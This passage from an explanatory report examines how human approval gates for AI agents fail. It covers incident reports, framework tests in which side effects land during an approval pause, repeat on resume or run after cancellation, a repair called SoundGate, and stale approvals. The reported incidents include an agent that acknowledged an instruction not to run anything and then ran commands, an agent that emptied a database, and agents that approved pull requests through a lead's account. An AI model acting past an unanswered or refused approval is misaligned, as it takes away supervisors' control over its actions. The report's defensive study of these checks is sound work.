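In other cases, an approval gate existed but failed. Crane cites a December 2025 incident involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. The check may have lost a race with the commands or may never have run, but Crane's summary is too short to tell which.

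In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, describes stopping a command while the agent was trying to connect to a small app's database, then finding the database already empty. Like Yue's messages, the stop was an attempt to interrupt an action already under way, not an answer to a request for approval.

Other gates are missing because users have turned on automatic approval, a setting that appeared in many of the file-damage reports Zhong and colleagues studied. Developers can build a gate where none exists, but when users turn one off because they get too many approval requests, developers need to make the requests fewer and better.

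The public record therefore indicates that most of the handful of well-described incidents had no enforced gate on the path. It can't support a claim about agents in general or give a failure rate for any of the products, because it contains only four bad outcomes from different products over a year, and nobody knows how many similar actions went well.

The reports are also a self-selected sample. A founder whose database disappears in nine seconds has more reason to publish an account than a supervisor who rejects a bad deletion at a working gate. All four established cases involve deletion, which victims tend to notice, and three involve coding agents, whose users are used to posting about software online. The absence of payments and emails from these cases is therefore not evidence that those actions are safer.

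Incident catalogues have these gaps too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry on Yue's inbox, rests on one news report, and the editors created it almost four months after the event. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in counting such cases because it sells a protection product called Agent Guardian. The collection may be useful for finding further incidents, but its total needs the same case-by-case checking that removed the Swedish television series.

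Lost races are probably also underrepresented because they are hard to see. In the refund example, the log looked correct even though the email had gone out too early, and the company might learn of the mistake only if the customer complained. To find such failures reliably, someone has to leave an approval unanswered on purpose and record what the software does in the meantime.

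## Do agent frameworks hold effects back while a person decides?

Developers often use the approval gate in a framework, a library that runs the agent loop and supplies controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. In July 2026 Khan published tests of six frameworks, including tests of what they do while an approval request is unanswered.

The tests use no language model. Each is a minimal workflow of ordinary program functions, with one control and one or two side effects. Each side effect is a log entry that the tool writes at its commit point, so the log shows when each effect occurred and how many times. Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure. In the approval test, for example, one branch asks for approval and a parallel branch performs an effect. The framework fails if the effect appears in the log before anyone has answered.

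Leaving out the model makes the tests repeatable, and every result was the same in at least three computing environments. But such tests can only show that a failure is possible, not how often it occurs in real agents.

Khan chose the frameworks to cover four ways of running work in parallel, and left out hosted agent platforms because outsiders cannot inspect them while they run. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

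| Framework | Parallel effect lands during the pause | Earlier work repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
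| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before the action | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | The effect lands late, but before the timeout is reported |

CrewAI's human-input feature prompts for feedback after a tool has run. It has no pause during which a parallel effect could occur, so Khan excludes it from the count for that failure.

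### Effects that land during the pause

In all five frameworks with a gate, an approval request pauses only its own branch of the workflow, so an email on a parallel branch in the same step still goes out. The confirmation email sent before the supervisor answered is an example.

In Khan's traces, the parallel effect finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver an answer. In LangGraph, the effect occurred during the pause in all 20 runs at every wait setting tested, from zero to two seconds. In a separate check, a LangGraph tool sent a real web request to a local server, and the request arrived about half a second before the scripted rejection.

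LangGraph runs work in rounds, called supersteps. In each round it starts every branch that is ready, waits for them all to finish, and then works out the next round. An approval request stops the next round from starting, but it doesn't stop the other branches in its own round.

Khan confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight tasks, including one approval gate and one to three side effects.

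| Position of the effect | Landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

No row has an exception, so the leak looks like a fixed result of scheduling rather than luck. On LangChain's forum, MSJavaScript made the opposite complaint in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, that an approval request stops too much when the rest of the workflow should carry on during a long wait. A respondent tested LangGraph 1.2.9 (Khan used 1.2.7) and found that a parallel task in the same round ran during the pause, but the task after it ran only once the answer had arrived.

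Moving the email to a later round would make it wait for the supervisor's answer, but the parallel branch would then continue and send it even if the answer was "no". To prevent this, the developer has to put the email behind the gate, on a path that the workflow takes only after a "yes".

### Work that runs twice

Suppose a single step pays the $400 refund and then asks the supervisor to approve the deletion. When she approves, LangGraph restarts the step and the customer receives another $400. In Khan's tests, both versions of LangGraph repeated the earlier effect. The other three frameworks with a gate did not, because they save completed work and reuse it on resume. Cloudflare describes a similar design for its Code Mode, in which a model writes a program that calls tools. After an approval, the program runs again from the top, but calls that already finished return their results from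 a log.

Effects can also repeat for reasons other than a restart after an approval. Khan found that if LangGraph crashed while saving its progress, a completed step could run again on one machine and not on another, and several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect. LangChain warns that in a newer approval mode, if a program submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

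The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In the refund example it works like this:

1. The company's software sends the payment service a $400 refund labelled "refund:closure-1187".
2. The service pays the money and stores the label with the result.
3. The step restarts, and the software sends the same request with the same label.
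4. The service finds the label, returns the stored result and pays nothing.

Each refund needs its own label, and every attempt at that refund must use it. Khan describes three ways to create the label. A developer can name the refund after its purpose, as above, and the name survives a restart because the same line of code produces it again. Software can also compute the label from the contents of the request, but if the contents are too sparse, two genuine $20 refunds to one customer would get the same label and she would receive only one. The third way is to use the identifier that some frameworks give each tool call, but if the framework issues a new identifier after a restart, the service treats the retry as a new refund and pays again.

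A key only works if something checks it. If the mail server doesn't check it, the company needs its own record of which emails it has sent. Keys also don't control order, so an email can be sent exactly once and still go out twenty minutes before the supervisor answers.

### Effects that land after a stop

For the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working and checked whether the effect still happened after the program reported the cancellation. The result depended on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the program, and the three frameworks tested with such code stopped the effect. When the same tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the program, the thread kept running and the effect happened. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code failed the test, because the language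 cannot interrupt a promise, its standard object for unfinished work.

The cancel button looks the same to an operator whether the deletion tool is asynchronous or runs on a thread. The customer's data survive if the tool is asynchronous, but if it runs on a thread, the tool deletes them after the screen has shown "cancelled".

The frameworks varied more in how they handled time limits. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, and the effects still happened after that limit expired. LlamaIndex passed the time-limit test. OpenAI's kit also stopped asynchronous tools cleanly, and it rejects a time limit on any tool it could not stop, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent.

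CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline until the tool had finished, then reported a timeout. Nothing took effect after that report, but a supervisor who reads "timed out" may assume that the refund failed and issue another one.

### Do real models trigger the leak?

Khan next measured how often models put an action that needs approval and at least one other call in the same turn, which could cause a leak. Models from five families attempted ten short tasks, 100 times each. Among runs that called the tool needing approval, GPT-4o made another call in the same turn 14% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash never.

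These averages cover tasks with very different rates. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs on a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, while Claude never combined them on the clean-up task but did in 34% of transfer runs. The rate also depended on how Khan connected to the model. Llama almost never combined calls when Khan reached it through a service that relays requests to many models, but through a more direct provider it did so in 90% of the clean-up runs that called the sensitive tool.

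In another experiment, Khan connected live models to a LangGraph workflow, using three tasks that tended to produce such plans. An effect occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

Every risky plan led to a leak. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

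The 215 leaks are evidence about workflows in which approval is a separate step beside the action, not evidence that models get sensitive actions past a gate on the tool. In the plans that counted as risky, the extra calls were harmless lookups. The test workflow then put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on a parallel branch. If the developer had attached the gate to the action's own tool, the same plan would have run only the lookups and held the action.

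Plans with two consequential actions are more worrying, because the developer may have put a gate on only one of them. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying people. The model requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan's tasks were chosen to elicit that behaviour, but they resemble the account closure, where a refund and an email also look independent.

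Evidence from tasks that Khan did not write points the other way. On τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns. About one in seven of those turns contained parallel calls, nearly all of them lookups. In 71 turns a model requested an action that would need approval, and none of those turns also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more such actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

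Khan therefore calls the gap latent, meaning that the failure is severe but models' current habits keep it rare. The frameworks do not enforce those habits, and a new model or a changed setting could end them. The habits matter for many tasks, since τ-bench's reference solutions need at least two consequential changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. The models in the study are no longer the newest, and they differed too much from one another for a company to assume that its own agent behaves like any of them.

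### What users have reported

Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports of these failures from other people, all in the trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work, five concern parallel approvals, and two concern cancellation.

The reports about repetition and cancellation describe the same behaviour as the tests. For example, one user's run restarted from the beginning on resume, and another's workflow ran to completion after being cancelled. The five reports about parallel approvals are weaker evidence. They describe software that mishandles several pending requests at once, such as by rerunning a step after only one of its two requests has been answered, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding.

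These reports include no confirmed case of the most serious failure in the tests harming anyone, and none of the well-documented incidents involved a lost race. Khan suggests that people may not notice the failure, or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but confirmed cases would also be missing if the failure were rare. The reports cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how many runs went well, and most of the reports come from LangGraph's large tracker.

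### Would a more durable system solve it?

Some developers avoid lost or repeated work by using a durable-execution system, which records each completed activity so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows how to build an approval gate on one such system. The workflow proposes an action and waits for a Signal, a message that carries the person's decision.

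Khan ran the same kinds of tests on Temporal. To check whether the earlier effect would repeat, he shut down the program during the wait, delivered the decision, and had a new program rebuild the workflow from its history. The effect happened only once, because Temporal returned the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

Temporal's pause held effects back no better than the pauses in the agent frameworks. An activity on a parallel branch took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval, and the later rejection could not stop it. Khan does not call this a broken guarantee, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others. An activity that ran past its time limit also took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Cancellation worked only for activities that send regular "heartbeat" messages, because Temporal delivers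 the cancellation request in its replies to those messages. A company that moved its account closures to Temporal would stop paying refunds twice, but it would still have to make the email wait for approval.

### Three options

Khan argues that a framework of this kind has only three options. The argument assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time and that each commits its effects independently. It also assumes that an approval request suspends only its own branch, and that no answer can arrive until the step returns control to the program that called it.

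Now suppose the refund request and the email share a step. If nothing delays the email until the supervisor has answered, it can go out during the pause, which is a leak. If the step's own schedule delays it, the framework is serialising, meaning effects in the step wait for one another instead of running in parallel. The remaining possibility is that a component outside that schedule holds the email and releases it after a decision. Khan calls such a component an admission point.

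The argument is close to a matter of definition, and Khan does not present it as a deep theorem. It is useful because it shows that better scheduling inside the step cannot both keep effects fully parallel and make them wait. A framework could build in its own admission point, so the argument does not show that a separate product is needed.

None of the frameworks serialised in Khan's tests, but developers can choose to serialise. LangChain also offers a ready-made approval component for agents. LangChain says that in the default "batched" mode, the component checks the model's tool calls before any tool runs, gathers those that need approval into one request, and waits. An email that needs no approval also waits if it is in the same turn. Strands Agents, a framework outside the study, lets developers gate a single call, which leaves the other calls in the turn free to run, or gate the whole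 batch, which holds every call until the person answers.

Serialising adds less delay here than it might seem. In their note on the change that introduced the batched design, LangChain's developers acknowledge that a slow tool with automatic approval would have to wait. But they also point out that the model cannot continue until every tool in the turn has finished. If the supervisor takes twenty minutes, running a two-second lookup after her answer instead of before it adds two seconds to the total.

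A batch gate covers less than an admission point, though, because it applies only to the calls in one model turn. Khan's results for LangGraph suggest that if the same workflow has a second branch that sends emails on its own, an email in the same round would still go out.

### SoundGate

Khan's own repair, SoundGate, is an admission point that runs as a separate program. The developer wraps each tool in a few lines of code that ask SoundGate for permission just before the tool acts. The request names the run, gives the effect a key and states whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then goes through the following checks in order:

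1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

If the refund and the email are both marked as needing approval, SoundGate holds both at 10:00. If the supervisor rejects both at 10:20, neither happens, and if a restarted step submits the refund again, SoundGate refuses it. A thread that keeps running after its run is cancelled can finish its calculations, but SoundGate refuses the effect at the end.

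Each effect gets its own decision, so the company has to keep related decisions consistent. If the supervisor rejects the refund but approves the email, the customer will be told about a refund that isn't coming. The developer also has to mark the email as needing approval, or SoundGate will release it immediately.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and also held back the parallel effect on Temporal. In the 1,200 live runs, it reduced the leaks from 215 to none. To test whether it interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations both with and without it, approving every change immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The outcome differed in eight of the 20 conversations, and SoundGate did better in three of those. Khan attributes the differences to randomness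 in the models, which is likely, but the sample is too small to measure a modest drop in the success rate.

Khan checked the core logic unusually thoroughly, proving its safety properties for a mathematical model of the program and comparing that model with the running code over 12 million operations without finding a mismatch. This process exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same effect twice. But the same person designed the failure tests and the repair, so it is not surprising that the repair passes them. Trials by other people on agents in daily use would give better evidence of whether the repair works.

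SoundGate can lose an effect because it is designed to prevent duplicates. It treats an effect as finished once it has released it, so if the company's software crashes after the release but before contacting the payment service, SoundGate rejects the next attempt as a duplicate and the customer never gets her $400. An idempotency key that the payment service checks avoids this problem because the service has a record of whether it has paid. If SoundGate is unavailable, the wrapped tools must not act, so an outage delays refunds but does not let them through unapproved.

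### Every path has to pass through the gate

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which was missing in the PocketOS incident. Khan traces this requirement to a 1972 report on computer security and states that the repair depends on it. The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but a company must also find every tool in its code that can change something. If a developer wraps the refund and the email but forgets the deletion, the deletion runs immediately and no error appears.

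A program that scans the code for unwrapped tools can catch some of these mistakes, but not calls inside third-party libraries. The operating system offers stronger protection. Khan set up Linux so that tools could contact SoundGate and nothing else on the network. If the developer forgets to wrap a deletion tool, it fails with a connection error the first time it runs, so the developer discovers the mistake before a customer does. Blocking network traffic does not stop a tool from changing local files. Preventing that requires separate restrictions, which Khan also tested.

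With this kind of network block, another component that can reach the payment service has to send the released refund. That component is also a natural place to keep the payment key, so that the agent never holds it.

Some actions have more than one commit point. For example, a payment service may reserve money on a card and collect it later. SoundGate can hold each stage separately, but if the supervisor approves the reservation and then rejects the collection, it cannot undo the reservation. The company has to decide which stage needs her approval, and it will usually be the one that cannot be reversed.

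### A fault or a design choice?

Frameworks run branches in parallel by design. This saves time and, as in *Agent-First Tool API*, keeps one pending request from blocking everything else. The LangGraph user who asked for a "partial pause" wanted more parallel execution.

LangGraph's developers seem to have deliberately let other branches keep running while one waits for approval. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, gui asked how a failed safety check could stop an agent running on another branch. A respondent explained that when one branch fails with an ordinary error, LangGraph cancels the others, but that the code explicitly exempts approval requests from this rule. This default is sensible if another branch is halfway through a calculation, but poor if it is about to send an email.

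Khan argues that the frameworks fall short of the contract their documentation implies, not that parallel branches should always wait for one another. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". On a more detailed page, OpenAI explains that the gated call does not execute and that the run pauses at the end of the turn. This second description fits the test results, since other calls in the turn can run before the pause begins, but a reader of the guide would not expect them to.

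The documentation has improved in some places since the study. Khan found no framework that documented effects on parallel branches. Strands Agents now lists as a rule that concurrent tools will execute unless something interrupts them. LangChain's page on LangGraph's basic pause still describes it as pausing "graph execution" and doesn't mention effects on parallel branches.

LangChain is moving its ready-made component away from serialising. In the newer "per-call" mode, each gated call waits for its own answer while ungated calls in the same turn run right away. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. If a company relies on the current default, its ungated confirmation email may no longer wait for the refund decision after an upgrade. The company can prevent this by requiring approval for the email too, or by setting the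 batched mode explicitly.

In one documented case, the same component ignores a rejection. Developers can supply a rule that decides whether a call needs approval, and the component applies the rule again when the run resumes. Suppose the rule requires approval only outside office hours, and the office opens at 9:00. The agent requests a refund at 8:55, and the supervisor rejects it at 9:05. The rule no longer requires approval, so the component ignores the rejection and pays the refund. LangChain therefore tells developers that the rule must give the same result both times, which it will if it depends only on the contents of the call, such as the amount.

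## Can an approval go out of date before it is used?

A gate that holds every effect until it is approved can still carry out a decision based on old facts. Suppose the agent reads at 10:00 that the company owes a customer $400, and the software holds the refund for approval. At 10:10 the customer phones, and a colleague who doesn't know about the pending request refunds her by hand. At 10:20 the supervisor approves the original refund, and the company pays again. The refund waited for approval, and the supervisor decided sensibly based on what she could see, but the company no longer owed the money. An idempotency key would not have prevented the second payment, because the colleague's refund had a different key or none.

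Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software then acts as if it hadn't. An outside fact that an approval depends on, such as the $400 debt, is a premise of that approval.

### Checking a file, then opening it

The textbook case comes from the Unix operating system, and Bishop and Dilger (1996) analysed it in detail in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. Some Unix programs run with full administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program can write to any file on the machine, so before it saves the user's data it has to check that the user is allowed to write to that file. It first calls "access" to check whether the user may write to the file with a given name, then calls "open" to open the file with that name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two calls,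 the program opens a file it never checked.

The flaw was already well known. In a 1994 post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, James warned that "access" returns "what was true", which may have changed by the time the program runs its next line.

According to Bishop and Dilger, the flaw requires an interval in which the program relies on an earlier result, and someone outside the program who can change what it relies on. The second condition also helps identify which of an agent's approvals could go out of date. A draft that only the agent can edit will stay the same while the supervisor reads it, provided the agent leaves it alone, but a customer record that forty employees can edit may change.

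The first of Unix programmers' two classic remedies is to hold a stable reference to the file. Unix looks up a path name afresh each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to a different file later. A file descriptor, which a program gets when it opens a file, points directly to that file, and no other program can redirect it. Careful programmers therefore write the program to open the file once and use the descriptor for everything else.

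The second remedy is to merge the check and the use into one atomic step, so that nothing can change between them. For example, Unix can check that a filename is unused and create the file in a single operation.

A stable reference fixes which file the program touches, but the file's contents can still change. Likewise, a refund tied to a customer number cannot go to another customer with the same name, but the intended customer's balance can change while the supervisor is deciding.

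### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same problem in agents that use a web browser. Such an agent captures the page, its model spends several seconds choosing an action, and the software then performs that action on whatever the page has become. The researchers write s_c for the state of the page at the check and s_u for its state at the use. Bind(a, s) is the concrete thing that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The flaw occurs when

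s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to a different target. The second condition matters more, since the target can't differ unless the page does. A new advertisement at the foot of the page changes the page but usually not the target. But if the agent has decided to click where it saw "Continue reading", and a subscription box then appears over that spot, the same click starts a subscription.

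The condition fits less well when the target stays the same but its meaning changes. For example, a "buy" button is still the same button after the price changes from $500 to $700. Jiang and colleagues cover such cases by allowing the target to be a value as well as an element on the page. These cases matter most for approvals. In the double-refund example, the customer and the amount are still as approved, but the reason for the payment no longer exists.

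The researchers' benchmark, DynWeb, has nine purpose-built cases. They added five on real websites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance and ran ten open-source agents on all 14.

| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription box covers the link the agent chose | 5 | 7 of 10, in every case |
| A value | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | All 10, in every case |
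| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | All 10, in both cases |

The three agents that handled layout changes select page elements by identity, whereas agents that use screen coordinates click whatever is at that position. An element's identity works much like a file descriptor. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting by identity doesn't protect against a changed price, because the agent still presses the right button.

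These results show that agents of very different designs act on old information when a page changes at the wrong time. The failure rates don't measure how often ordinary browsing goes wrong, because the researchers scheduled the pages they built to change while the agent was busy. Two of the real-site cases also ask for a share price or the Bitcoin price, which update every few seconds, and count an outdated figure as a failure.

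### Looking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is software that starts recording changes when the agent captures the page and checks the record immediately before each action. If nothing relevant has changed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user.

The test used one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if any run went wrong. Without validation, all 14 cases failed, and adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. With validation, none failed, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the model's typical reasoning time of 5 to 15 seconds.

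Cancelling an action counts as a success in this test, even though the user still doesn't have the ticket. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause needless pauses. A check also catches only the changes it looks for. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds between an agent looking at the screen and clicking, and found that comparing screenshots misses changes that aren't visible on screen.

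Validation also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, with page changes scheduled around the time of the action, two actions went wrong in one test and three in the other. Jiang and colleagues could not close this gap from outside the browser, because a page runs its own scripts and browsers give other programs no standard way to freeze it. They propose that browsers accept an action together with a precondition, such as "press this button if the price still reads $500". The browser would check the condition and press the button in one step, or refuse and let the agent look again. This is the second Unix remedy, and it works only if whatever holds the changing data supports it.

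### Races between two tool calls

Things can also change between one tool call and the next. An agent might see in a calendar that Tuesday at three is free, then book it after someone else has taken it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, August 2025) was the first study of TOCTOU in language-model agents. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, takes 66 tasks from an existing test suite for agents, covering banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Lilienthal and Hong examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found a possible race in 56, where an earlier call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed.

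In the first of three defences tested, software rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of plans with a possible race only from 55 to 53.

The second defence was automatic detection. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked the pairs of calls that could form a race, and a monitor then looked for those pairs. It detected 25% of the races in the benchmark's own sequences and 14% of those in the agent's plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the missed races to the reliance on tool descriptions. Whether it matters that the agent reads an inbox before sending an email depends on what the user asked for, which the descriptions don't include.

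The third defence, tool fusing, combines two calls into one tool, so the model no longer has to read the first result before requesting the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a race fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain why so few executed runs contained a race when 55 of the plans did. The timing result is more reliable, because removing the model from the middle removes its thinking time.

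### Why a shorter gap is still a gap

Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, but a fused tool still reads the calendar and then books the slot. Another program can take the slot in the remaining 0.07 seconds, unless the calendar service itself checks and books in one step. The short gap makes this rare on any one attempt, but a busy system makes many attempts. If something changes during the gap for one refund in 10,000, a company that makes 50,000 refunds a year will make about five bad ones.

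Changes also tend to cluster around the time of the action. A customer who emails to close her account may phone about it the same morning. The agent's own earlier steps can also make later approvals stale. This happened at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup that Manji (2026) studied from the inside in *Who Approved This?*. Agents there had built eight pull requests (proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join the shared code), each based on the one below it. An engineer's account approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. Just after 17:16, an agent merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds.

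Each merge changed the code in the pull request below it, so when the agent reached that one, its approval was for an older version. Six of the seven merges therefore relied on out-of-date approvals, even though those approvals were less than 13 minutes old. The automatic tests on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

No harm followed, because the company protected its main branch more strictly. On that branch, the code-hosting platform GitHub cancels an approval when the code changes, so the combined change needed a new approval before it could be merged.

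### The longest gap is the person

An approval request may wait hours before a person sees it, while the model's own thinking takes seconds. Merge times for pull requests give a rough idea of the wait. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports a median of 2.2 hours for merged agent pull requests that drew a review or comment. Across all merged agent pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes, so the typical wait depends heavily on whether anyone engages with the request. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening to merging was 21.7 hours once the review rule was in force, though this includes time finishing the code and waiting in a queue.

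People who run agents often accept long waits. In 7 of the 20 deployed systems that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined closely, people review the agent's work on a relaxed schedule. Many tools also set no time limit on approval requests. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, could determine how long requests stay open in five of the agent programs he tried, and four of them wait indefinitely. That count comes from his notes, and he did not record which versions he used.

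The longer an approval waits to be used, the more likely it is to go out of date. If changes that would alter the decision happened at random, once a day on average (an invented rate, for illustration), the chance of at least one during a wait of t days would be 1 − e^(−t).

| Wait between reading the facts and acting | Chance that the approval is out of date |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.002% |
| 20 minutes | 1.4% |
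| 2.2 hours | 9% |
| 8 hours | 28% |
| 21.7 hours | 60% |
| 7 days | 99.9% |

A request that waits eight hours overnight for approval is about 12,000 times as likely to go out of date as one that waits two seconds. After a wait that long, cutting a second from the software's own delay barely reduces the risk.

The percentages depend on the assumed rate of change. An approval that waits eight hours goes stale 0.3% of the time if a relevant change comes once in a hundred days, and almost always if one comes every hour. The company needs to know how often changes occur in the facts behind an approval. A customer's outstanding balance, for example, may change far less often than a flight price.

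Saving the exact request doesn't stop an approval from going out of date. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a design that stores the complete call and resumes it after approval with "no parameter drift", so the amount and recipient stay the same. This is useful, but the saved call would still pay $400 to the customer whom a colleague had refunded at 10:10. Real products have had this kind of fault. Santos-Grueiro (2026) analysed 17 fixed security advisories in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, and in 5 of them an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

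### Giving approvals an expiry time

One response is to let approvals expire. An expiry time controls how long an approval remains valid, whereas the time limits in Cloudflare's expense example control how long the software waits for an answer.

An approval with an expiry time can still be out of date when it is used, depending on when the expiry period starts. Suppose the agent reads the account at 9:00, the supervisor clicks "approve" at 17:00, and the software sends the refund a second later. If a ten-minute expiry period starts at the click, the approval is still valid, although the facts are eight hours old. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measure an approval's age from when the system observed the facts. The company could do the same, and could also have the software reread the account when the supervisor opens the request, so that she decides based on current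 facts.

Shraga and colleagues studied software that adjusts a running system, such as a sensor network, and needs approval for each adjustment. They intended the approver to be a language model, but their main experiment used a fixed rule instead so that every approval was correct when given. Across five simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions were no longer acceptable eight steps later.

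The effect of delay on verdicts varied by simulator. In two simulators, the rule's verdict changed after a single step for nearly half of all proposed actions, including ones it had first rejected, and longer delays made little difference. In a third, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A single expiry time for every kind of approval would therefore be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

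The researchers instead estimated a separate lifetime for each approval by dividing the gap between the current value and the limit by how fast the value had recently been changing. If a supervisor approves a $500 ticket with a $600 limit, and the price has been moving by about $10 an hour, the approval should last about ten hours. If the ticket were $550 when approved, the approval should last about five hours.

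This method reduced the share of correct approvals that expired before use to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor-network simulator, a fixed deadline lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200 because it rejected approvals that were still good. The estimated lifetimes left the score at −960, with no expired approvals.

This result is promising, but it comes from one simulator. Recent changes don't always predict the next one, so the method would miss a sudden jump in fare from $500 to $700, as in DynWeb. It also works only for quantities with a limit. Whether a colleague has already paid the refund is a yes-or-no fact, so the software has to check it again.

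Shraga and colleagues propose a "freshness contract" that would apply in either case. Each approval records the action, the facts the system checked, when it observed them, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and what should happen if the approval is no longer valid. They warn that doing nothing is not always safe. Holding the money and asking again is sensible when approval for a refund has expired, but further delay in repairing a failing server might do more damage than the approved repair would.

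### What it costs to ask again

When an approval expires, someone has to give a new one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in how often to request it. If software prompts people too rarely, the agent keeps permissions that no longer fit the situation, but if it prompts them too often, they tire of answering and choose broad options such as "remember my approval". Those broad approvals can be worse than the outdated ones that expiry was supposed to prevent, because nobody reconsiders an approval that covers all future refunds.

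Elapsed time is also a poor guide to whether anything relevant has happened. An access token may remain valid after its task has ended, or expire halfway through a task that is going well. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, finds that lingering permissions and stale files have the same root cause, which is that software checks once and then keeps relying on the result indefinitely. One system in his survey, PORTICO, gives an agent time-limited permissions and withdraws them as soon as the part of the task that needed them is finished. Joshi similarly argues that stopping a run should withdraw its open approval requests. Otherwise a supervisor could approve a refund for a job that has already been cancelled.

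In Manji's data, which cover less than three weeks, the platform cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of the company's 332 pull requests because the code had changed. The team approved 83 of those 84 again before merging, so the cancellations rarely blocked work for long. One of the two engineers surveyed said that approving an unchanged set of edits again took "close to zero effort".

That ease is partly a concern, because a person who gets many routine requests may stop looking for the one that matters. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new material was a routine update from the main branch, and the same engineer said that re-approving unchanged edits added little. It is also unclear how many of the new approvals involved a person, since agents submitted some of the company's approvals through the technical lead's account.

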